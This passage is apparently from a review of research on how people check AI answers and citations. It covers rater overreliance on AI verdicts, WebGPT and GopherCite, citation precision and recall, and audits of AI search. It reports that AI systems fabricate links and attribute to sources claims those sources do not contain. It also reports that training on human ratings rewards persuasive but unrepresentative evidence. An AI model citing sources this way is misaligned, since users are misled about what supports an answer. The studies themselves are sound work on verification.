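| Reasoning, confidence or both, without a verdict (two displays) | More accurate | No reliable change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No reliable change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
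| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
| All of these, with confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts, without confidence | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Quotations with search results were the only help that raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right, and scored 64.0% where it was wrong, compared with 61.5% unaided. The paper gives two figures for overall unaided accuracy, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The unaided figures for right and wrong verdicts average out to about 67.3%, so the gain was probably six points rather than four.

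Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate group where the checker was right (86%). Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they got only about 45% of the sentences right where it was wrong, far below the unaided 61.5%. They relied on the checker too much even though every display warned them in several places that the information might mislead them. The overreliance persisted in a further experiment, where raters could double their hourly pay by getting 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the full reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong.

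The advantage of leaving out the verdict is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The verdict on its own and the two displays without a verdict also lowered accuracy where the checker was wrong. One of these effects was almost as large as that of a verdict with confidence, but it narrowly missed significance (p just above 0.05). Reasoning can reveal the model's verdict even without the final label, for example when a paragraph explains why each claim holds. The safest conclusion is that quotations alone are better than the complete output on sentences like these, while the displays in between are hard to rank.

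The gain from quotations could also be due to chance. If none of the nine displays had any effect, at least one would still produce a p-value as low as 0.023 roughly one time in six. The gain is more believable because it matches what Si and colleagues found with passages, and because the pattern of results has a plausible explanation. The checker searched for both supporting and contradicting pages, so its quotations could be accurate and useful even when its verdict was wrong. In the experiment by González and colleagues, by contrast, the passage was the one that had produced the wrong answer.

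Raters who saw opposing outputs scored 64.9% overall, and their accuracy was close to that of unaided raters, whether the checker was right or wrong. They may have ignored the outputs because two full outputs contained twice as much text as any other display. Jain and colleagues also note that they had not trained the checker to argue for both sides.

Raters were slower with every display than when working alone, and slowest when shown only search results. In the study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, people were much faster with an explanation than with passages. Raters who do their own research also have to read the AI's material, so a display that helps them may not save time.

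### Practice changes the result

To see how much the quotations could add to the combined system, the researchers collected more ratings with that display and let everyone from the earlier experiments take part again. They again took a majority vote on each sentence, and it was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful ones. With the checker's verdicts on the rest, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the checker alone.

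Part of that improvement may come from practice rather than from the quotations. The 89.3% came from the first round, while many of the people behind the 91.3% could have done the task before. Jain and colleagues mention this possibility, and their last round of experiments makes it more plausible. By then, unaided raters had improved considerably, partly from doing similar work for other teams. They were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the doubtful ones, up from 67.3% in the second.

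| Source of the votes on the doubtful sentences | Accuracy of the combined system, last round |
|---|---|
| Raters without help | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Raters with quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

For these practised raters, quotations made no measurable difference, and the fullest display made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw everything were right on 70.0% of these, four points lower than raters without help (p = 0.004). The checker was the same, and its advice on these sentences was still right only 60.5% of the time, so following it lowered the raters' accuracy more now that they could do better alone.

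A display that helps new raters may therefore be useless or harmful to the same people a few months later, so testing it once may not be enough if it will be used for years. Showing the checker's verdict did the most damage on the doubtful 280 sentences because the verdict was least reliable there. On sentences where the checker was very confident, showing the verdict could raise people's accuracy, but the checker was then more accurate than the people, so there was little need for human raters. Using quotations for some sentences and the fuller displays for others did not beat using one display throughout.

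### Other tasks and newer models

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested the same choice with people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents. They had a model fill in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, for each of three popular-science articles about threatened animals. They then replaced some entries with plausible wrong ones, such as changing a study's location from Scotland to Alberta, so that on average 30% of the entries participants saw were wrong.

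The 162 participants were split into three groups of 54. Only one group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
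| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

(The last row follows from the two rows above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

The difference in overall accuracy was small enough to be chance, but the difference in error detection was very large. People who read explanations missed more than half of the errors. They also reported more trust in the AI that produced the answers, but they didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages.

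The way the explanations were produced probably made this result worse than it would have been with an independent check. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they actually prompted the model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model's explanation disputed the answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people respond when they mistake a one-sided justification for an independent check.

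One drawback of passages was that participants who saw them accepted fewer answers than were correct, especially when an answer summarised several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't confirm from three paragraphs. Participants with the full article judged these summary answers most accurately, although their lead over the passages group was not significant.

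Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm from explanations. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and could click to open two evidence documents. Half the verdicts were wrong. People who also saw an explanation of the verdict accepted 39.5% of the wrong ones. Those who instead saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain accepted 32.1%, and those who saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and score accepted 35.5%. These differences could be due to chance.

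The explanations did reduce how much people read. Participants without an explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. Warren and colleagues argue that explanations need not cause overreliance when the evidence is readily available. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no group received explanations without access to the evidence. Participants also chose between using a verdict and doing more research, so they could easily decline a verdict without calling it wrong. This may have kept acceptance low in all groups. They also declined 27% of the correct verdicts.

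In three of the four experiments, a written explanation with a verdict led people to miss more of the AI's mistakes. In the fourth, Warren and colleagues found no reliable difference between people with and without an explanation. The experiments were very different, so this disagreement is unsurprising.

| | Claims or answers | Model behind the display | How often the AI output was right |
|---|---|---|---|
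| Si and colleagues | Statements written to fool people | GPT-3.5 | 78% |
| Jain and colleagues | Doubtful sentences from Gemini's answers | Trained Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% |
| Irons and colleagues | Data extracted from popular-science articles | GPT-OSS-20B | 70% |
| Warren and colleagues | Claims from fact-checking websites | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 50% |

The studies also differed in how freely participants could check other sources. Jain and colleagues let raters search the web, while Si and colleagues discouraged searching and Warren and colleagues set a time limit partly to prevent it. People who can search can recover from a misleading explanation instead of relying only on what the display shows. Yet the overreliance in the DeepMind experiment appeared among people who could search, so access to other sources doesn't remove the effect.

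All four models were much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, and the researchers chose or constructed difficult cases in which errors were common. People using a better model in everyday life would see wrong verdicts less often, but none of the experiments shows whether they would then trust the remaining wrong explanations more. Only Jain and colleagues followed raters over several rounds. Practice made those raters better at the task, but it didn't make the checker's reasoning any safer to show them.

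## Checking whether a cited source supports the answer

In the DeepMind experiment, a program checked every quotation against its source extract before a fact-checker saw it. Chatbot users usually get only a numbered link and have to make that comparison themselves. A working link is little evidence that the statement is true, because the page may not mention the statement, may differ slightly from it, or may be wrong.

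### Five checks in order

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Harwick lighthouse opened to visitors in 1911 and adds a link. Someone who wants to rely on that year has five things to check.

| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link leads to an error page, or nobody ever published the cited book |
| Does it contain the passage? | The page describes Harwick's harbour and never mentions the lighthouse |
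| Does the passage support the statement? | The passage says that builders completed the lighthouse in 1911 |
| Is the source fit for the question? | The passage says that visitors first came in 1911, but it is from a novel set in Harwick |
| Does anything important contradict it? | The town's records say that visitors first came in 1974 |

The later checks are harder. A program can test whether a link opens and whether a quotation is on the page. Someone has to read the passage to see whether it supports the statement, and needs to know something about the subject to judge the source. Looking for contradictions takes a new search, which is never complete because an unread page might contradict the statement.

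A failed check doesn't show that the statement is false. The system could give the right year, 1974, but cite a dead link. The reader then has no more reason to believe the year than if the system had cited nothing.

The checks also assume that the reader can tell which source belongs to which statement. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a 2026 position paper, argues that this is often unclear in the long reports written by deep research agents, which are AI systems that plan and run many searches before writing. According to the paper, the agents' records may list their actions without showing which source backs each claim, which can make checking slow or impossible.

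### How cited answers began

Two early systems show why developers wanted models to cite sources, and both teams immediately saw the limits of the idea. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a simple text browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it quoted a passage, the program saved the text with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved passages and wrote its answer from them.

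The researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They used the comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

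Nakano and colleagues required references mainly to help the raters, who would otherwise have had to research every answer themselves. Raters find it easier to agree on whether passages support a claim than on whether the claim is true. But a model trained on such ratings is rewarded for passages that raters find convincing, even if those passages don't fairly reflect the evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in questions and sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

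A year later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It sends the question to Google Search, reads the pages that come back, and writes an answer followed by one quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the program restricts it to text that appears word for word in a retrieved page. The quotation therefore passes the first two checks, that the source exists and that it contains the quoted words.

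People rated the rest, marking an answer "plausible" if it was a sensible reply to the question and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could be one without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. The raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why.

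GopherCite's answers passed both tests for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that needed longer explanations. When it could decline the roughly 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

### Supported and false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the drink's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

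Across the whole set, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, scored almost as well on the combined measure (21.2%), and more of its answers were true (31.0% against 22.4%). GopherCite matched Gopher's combined score only because its answers were more often informative.

The raters' comments suggest that they knew the answers weren't literally true. A strict judge could have rejected the Red Bull answer for lack of support, since reporting a slogan isn't the same as claiming it is true. The fireman answer relies on an unsuitable source, because a novel isn't a guide to what real firemen do.

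Menick and colleagues trace part of the problem to the rule that every answer needs a quotation. Few people would bother to write that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a system that must quote has nothing to quote for the true answer. Another of their examples is "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which is easy to believe but would take a list of every president's occupations to support. A system that shows only what it can quote will therefore tend to leave out such true statements.

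### Citation recall and citation precision

To compare systems, researchers usually turn these judgments into two measures from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). **Citation recall** is the share of an answer's statements whose citations fully support them. **Citation precision** is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to. Liu and colleagues count each sentence as one statement and leave out only sentences that aren't about the outside world, such as a question to the user.

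A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. With *F* for the citations that support their whole sentence, *P* for the partial ones that count under this rule, and *N* for all citations:

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

The following invented answer about the lighthouse has four sentences and five citations, to pages A to E.

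| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Builders completed the Harwick lighthouse in 1911. | A | A gives the year |
| The tower is 31 metres tall and has a granite base. | B, C | B gives only the height, C only the granite base |
| The town opened it to visitors in 1974. | D, E | D gives the year, E is about another lighthouse |
| About 20,000 people visit it each year. | none | |

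The citations fully support the first three of the four sentences, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. The last sentence has no citation, which lowers only recall. Pages A and D each support a whole sentence, and B and C together support another, so all four count toward precision. Page E adds no support, so precision is 4/5, or 80%, but recall is unaffected.

Recall and precision are both needed because a system can raise one while lowering the other. It could raise recall by citing dozens of pages after every sentence, or reach 100% precision by citing a source only for the one sentence it is sure of.

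Now suppose the system drops page E and finds a page that gives the number of visitors. Recall is 4/4 and precision is 5/5. Both stay at 100% even if page D is the tourist website that misprints 1974 as 1947 and the system copies the wrong year. They measure only whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether page D is reliable or whether other pages contradict it.

An answer can also score well on citation support without answering the question. Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. It copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so the citations supported the statements even though the question was about society.

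### The search engines of early 2023

Liu and colleagues asked each of four AI search engines 1,450 questions in February and March 2023, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers against the cited pages. The annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
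| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The averages became the best-known result, often repeated as "only half of AI search answers are supported". YouChat lowered that average considerably because it left most of its sentences without support. The other three engines averaged 65% recall. All four figures are for products from more than three years ago.

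Answers seemed more useful on engines whose citations were less accurate. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest rating. Across the four engines, the correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96. Liu and colleagues think this is because engines that stay close to the wording of their sources rarely misstate them but may copy sentences that don't fit the question, while engines that write more freely produce answers that read better but stray further from the sources.

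The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on four averages that differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The result does show that raters who score answers for usefulness won't necessarily notice poor citations.

### Links that lead nowhere

Audits since 2025 have covered more of the five checks. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an extract from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. An ordinary Google search for the same extracts returned the original article among the first three results.

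The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3's answers to 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages. Grok 2 often linked to the publisher's home page instead of the article. Other links led to copies on sites such as Yahoo News, where a reader could check the words but not get them from the original publisher. The researchers ran each query once, with tools that companies have since replaced, and few people use a chatbot to identify an extract. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often everyday answers are wrong.

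AI systems still invent links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses given by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. It also notes that the usual tests of support assume every link works, which makes systems look better than they are. If 10% of a system's links are invented and 90% of the rest support their statements, only 81% of all its citations support their statements.

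A dead link may still refer to a real source. In *Verified Misguidance*, a 2026 audit, Seo, Jeong and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to unreachable pages, depending on the model. One answer about climate change cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment on a US government website that had shut down months earlier. The source was excellent, but readers couldn't check it through the link.

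### How often the page supports the statement

Seo and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity in March and April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions were the titles of 11,200 posts from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers chose communities where good answers require expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe, such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement.

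The models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. A program tried to download every cited page and succeeded for 63% of the citations. Removing unusable ones, such as fragments of code, left 761,495 citations to judge. GPT-4o mini compared the text around each citation with the text of the cited page and chose one of five labels.

| Label | What the judge found | Share of citations |
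|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page says the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page contains related material, but not for this claim | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The main claim isn't on the page | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues report that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources". That figure adds up only the last two rows, so it leaves out contradicted citations, which most readers would call a failure. If all four lower rows count, 38.8% of citations fall short of full support. "Fabricated" refers to the claim, not the cited page. In most of the failures, the page is real but doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it.

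Failures of the second check, whether the source contains the passage, are far more common than subtle misreadings. These failures should be easier to catch, but the reader has to go through the whole page to be sure the passage isn't there.

The judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with the majority label on 90.5% of 200 citations that three people had also labelled. But it read text that a program had extracted from each page, so if the program lost a table or chart, the judge would have labelled a claim based on that table or chart as fabricated.

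A larger problem affects the comparison between companies. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the text that belongs to each citation. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues had to take a window of two sentences around each citation marker, which they acknowledge can include text the citation wasn't meant to support. This difference may explain some of the gap between GPT-5, with a failure rate of 42.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 12.3%. It can't explain all the variation between models, because Perplexity's two models went through the same procedure and had rates of 34.1% and 18.0%. The one with the lower rate reasons before it answers, and it gave half as many citations.

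Citation accuracy figures differ between tests, so it would be unwise to quote any one percentage as the rate at which chatbots cite correctly. FACT, a separate test that checks whether the content at a link supports the claim, gave citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The audit by Seo and colleagues also doesn't cover models released after April 2026.

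### Whether the source is fit for the question

A cited page can support a statement and still be unreliable. To measure reliability, Seo and colleagues sorted the cited pages by subject and type of publisher, and scored each combination from 1 to 5. In medicine, an official institution or research paper scores 5, while a personal blog or forum scores 1. In programming, a forum scores 5 because developers' forums are respected there. A panel of 100 people with knowledge of the subjects largely agreed with the scores.

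By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. The share was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other pages. The score depends on the type of page, not its contents, so a doctor's careful blog fails and an outdated government page passes. It also uses the subject of the page instead of the subject of the question, so a page can pass even if it has little to do with what the user asked.

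GPT-5 cited suitable sources more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its citations were far more likely not to support the claims they were attached to. Unsuitable sources made up 8.0% of GPT-5's citations, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which drew almost a third of its citations from blogs. A reader who judged citations by the name of the website would have trusted GPT-5's more, but often wouldn't have found the claim on the page.

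The wording of an answer is also little help in judging whether its citations support it. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and those citations supported their answers. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations did not support their answers.

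Longer answers have more citations that can fail. Between 71% and 96% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one citation that failed on support, on suitability or on a third score for whether the page's purpose matched the question. These percentages don't measure how many answers were wrong, because Seo and colleagues didn't judge whether the answers were true, and one failed citation among a dozen may concern a minor detail.

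In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) assessed by hand the credibility of 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave for 30 questions in July 2025. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on each of five criteria: how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. The average totals ranged from 11.65 out of 20 for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.48 for ChatGPT. One author did the scoring and settled the results with the other. The totals measure the credibility of the sources, not how often a source supported the sentence that cited it.

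Ouyang and Narechania's scores show why checking that a source exists comes first. The Chinese chatbot Qwen had the second-highest score for authority (3.22) and the lowest for accuracy (2.27). When a reference didn't exist, the researchers gave it the lowest score for accuracy and relevance but judged its authority from the details the chatbot supplied. An invented article attributed to a respected journal could therefore score well on authority.

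### Citations attached after the answer was written

Neither of these 2026 studies included a search for sources that contradict the cited one. That search matters most when the system writes its answer first and then finds a citation, as in some approaches covered by Schreieder and colleagues' survey.

WebGPT and GopherCite differ on this point. WebGPT collects its quotations and then writes an answer from them. GopherCite writes the answer and then the quotation, so that, with *c* for the retrieved pages:

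P(answer, quotation | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(quotation | answer, question, *c*)

The last factor is the probability of a quotation given an answer that has already been written. GopherCite writes the answer with the pages in its context, so the answer may well come from them, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Menick and colleagues state that the quotation need not show why the model gave its answer.

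The risk is greater when a model answers from its training and only then searches for a citation. Suppose it answers that the Harwick lighthouse opened to visitors in 1911, then searches for "Harwick lighthouse opened 1911". The best match is a local history page saying that "the lighthouse opened in 1911", meaning that its lamp was first lit that year. The page exists, contains the passage and is a reasonable source, so only a careful reader would notice that it doesn't mention visitors. If the model had searched for "When did the Harwick lighthouse open to visitors?", it might have found the town's page with the year 1974.

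Because the search terms contained the mistake, the search favoured pages that seemed to agree with it. González and colleagues found a weaker form of this problem in passages chosen by the system that gave the answer. The problem makes citations less useful for catching errors, because a wrong answer will come with a matching page almost as readily as a right one.

A search run after the answer is written can also correct it, if the system can change the answer. Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 method that edits a finished text to reflect the evidence it finds, then cites that evidence. The method's value depends on whether it searches for evidence on the question or only for pages that match the text.

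Collecting quotations first does not remove the problem either, since WebGPT worked that way and its developers still worried about cherry-picking. They suggested training models to look for evidence against an answer as well as for it. Menick and colleagues suggested the same, and give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others failed to reproduce its result. A reader who checks only the cited study will find that it supports the answer.

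Readers can do a rough version of this check by searching for the question without the answer. For the lighthouse, they would leave out "1911" and see which year other pages give.

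## The effect of citations on trust in right and wrong answers

Many people never compare the linked page with the answer that cites it. The link can still change what they believe, because it suggests that a source exists and that anyone could check it. Researchers can measure this effect by showing people answers with good links, bad links or no links. If bad links raise trust as much as good ones, the content of the sources isn't causing the increase.

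### Links chosen at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a test of this kind with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant typed ten of their own questions into a website, which passed them to GPT-4 and displayed the answers, cutting any that were longer than three sentences down to three. After reading each answer, the participant rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

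About a third of the participants saw no citations, a third saw one per answer and a third saw five. The site found the citations by sending the finished answer to Google and taking the top results. Nobody checked whether those pages supported the answer, so the "valid" links were only likely to be relevant. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the site replaced the links with ones it had found for other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might link to a page about cooking. The citations appeared only as numbers, and people saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over one.

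| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

People trusted answers with one or five citations significantly more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The gain was small, about 0.4 points or a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of link, controlling for age, education, politics and other characteristics. Compared with no links, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and random links raised it by 0.13. The researchers conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, and that their quality also matters.

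Both conclusions are less certain than they sound. The standard error of the 0.13 gain is about 0.1 by a rough calculation, so random links may have added nothing.

The gap between relevant and random links is also hard to explain. People could tell that a link was random only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for about one cited answer in ten. To lower the average by 0.27 points, those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each, but answers whose random links people had looked at averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average cited answer. Ratings also didn't fall after a check, so finding an irrelevant link doesn't seem to have made people suspicious of later answers.

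The group with random links may have contained more people who give low ratings. Each person rated ten answers, and the published analysis treats these ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups look significant.

People usually couldn't know which kind of link they had, so the best estimate of the effect of a citation's mere presence is the difference between all cited answers and all uncited ones, which is 0.4 points. This difference is probably real, but if people's ratings are moderately consistent from question to question, it is only about twice its standard error. The published significance level (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence. The experiment also can't show whether citations raise trust in wrong answers, because nobody judged which of GPT-4's answers were right.

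### Who looked at the addresses

People moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once, including 24 of the 96 who saw one citation per answer and 59 of the 101 who saw five. The rate didn't change noticeably over the ten questions.

Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation number as checking. This showed the person a web address, which at most indicates whether the site looks relevant or reputable, so it is far from comparing a statement with a source. Some of these checks may also have been accidental, since the mouse can cross a number on its way to the slider. Such accidents are more likely with five numbers than with one, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

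The site couldn't record whether someone looked the answer up in another window or already knew it. Participants chose their own questions, but they had to think of ten and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. The 9.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people check answers that matter to them.

Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this account, doubt leads people to check. But participants rated their trust after checking, so seeing an address unrelated to the question could also have caused the doubt. A difficult question might also have led participants both to check the sources and to give a low rating. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it assigned the links at random but let participants choose whether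 to check them.

If doubt does come first, citations offer little protection against the most dangerous errors, wrong answers that sound right, because people would check only the answers that already seem odd to them.

### One bad link among good ones

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment at about the same time, with 4,927 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. They collected Google's AI-written answers to nine searches, on topics such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Each participant saw all nine answers. One group of 785 saw them with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

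References raised both trust and willingness to share, whether or not all the links were good. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken".

For seven of the nine searches, the researchers made the version with bad links by replacing one reference in the answer with a broken, invalid or invented one. They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's references for them were already invented. Each participant saw either the altered or the original answer to each search, chosen at random, so the comparison is between ratings by the same people.

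The "invalid" answers differed from the valid ones by only one link, so anyone who didn't click it saw almost the same screen. The result shows that one bad reference did not reduce trust in an answer. It doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad, or whether they would trust an answer less after finding a bad one. The researchers also didn't change the wording of the answers, so an answer with a bad link wasn't necessarily wrong.

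Li and Aral's evidence that references raise trust is stronger than that of Ding and colleagues. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They also repeated the analysis with group labels randomly reshuffled among participants, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and the effect was still significant by this test.

References significantly raised trust for searches about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics, which included gun control, immigration, vaccines and climate change. People may have firmer opinions on some of these six and so depend less on a reference, although this explanation fits vaccine schedules poorly. References had more effect on people without a college degree and on people who had never worked in technology. How often someone used AI search made no significant difference,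 so familiarity alone may not make people less sensitive to references.

People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on each answer than people who saw the same text without them. But among everyone who saw an AI answer, those who trusted it more clicked more and spent less time on it. References may lead some people to look further and others to move on sooner.

The experiment also showed one group a line saying that a certain percentage of users had found the information helpful. The researchers drew that percentage at random, but people still trusted answers with high percentages more than answers with low ones. They had no way to know that the number was meaningless. Relying on other users' opinions is often sensible, and the same may be true of relying on references.

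Another group saw answers with statements marked green if a search had found similar content, and orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing. These answers got lower trust scores than unmarked ones, even when some statements were marked green. A reference suggests that the answer has support, while colour marks also show where support is missing. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to prefer references, although the colours give people more information about what to check.

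### Votes for answers with more citations

Both of these experiments measured how people rated one answer at a time. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which of two answers people prefer. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website typed in their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models.

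They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores. If *s*_A and *s*_B are the scores of the two systems, and *d* is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, then:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B + β*d*)))

The weight β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. A β of 0 means the feature makes no difference. The researchers standardized each difference so that the weights are comparable.

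| Feature of the answer | β |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Citations that support the statement | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the statement | 0.27 |
| Citations that contradict the statement | Not significant |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Each standard deviation increase in supporting citations was associated with about 34% higher odds of winning (a weight of 0.29), compared with about 31% for irrelevant citations (0.27). The last three rows come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, in which a language model compared each cited page with the statement citing it.

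Miroyan and colleagues call their whole analysis correlational. People preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, so some of the apparent appeal of citations may come from length. Many of the irrelevant citations the researchers inspected were close misses, such as a page on a related subject or a statement that went slightly beyond its source, and voters could easily have taken them for support. The lack of a clear effect for contradicting citations doesn't show that people noticed them, because such citations are rare (1.1% in the 2026 audit by Seo and colleagues) and their effect is hard to measure.

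Voters did care which websites an answer cited. They tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. Readers can easily see a website's name without opening the page, but it is harder to tell whether the page supports a sentence.

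A vote for an answer also doesn't necessarily mean the voter believes it, since voters may like citations as something to read next. But developers who train a model on such votes reward it for an irrelevant link almost as much as for a good one.

### What users say about sources, and a larger test

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. This project is separate from the fact-checking experiment with Qwen2.5 that Warren also led.

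In interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, most saw sources as proof. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although the same person had followed links from AI systems to websites that didn't exist. Some wanted ten sources, while others thought one good source was enough. Another participant said they would click on a link, but probably not when in a hurry. Several preferred short extracts from the source because these show exactly which words the answer relies on.

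In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 14 people said they always did and 39 never. Searching online was the most common method, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and looking at what other people had said on the subject. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing answers from several chatbots. About four in five had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month.

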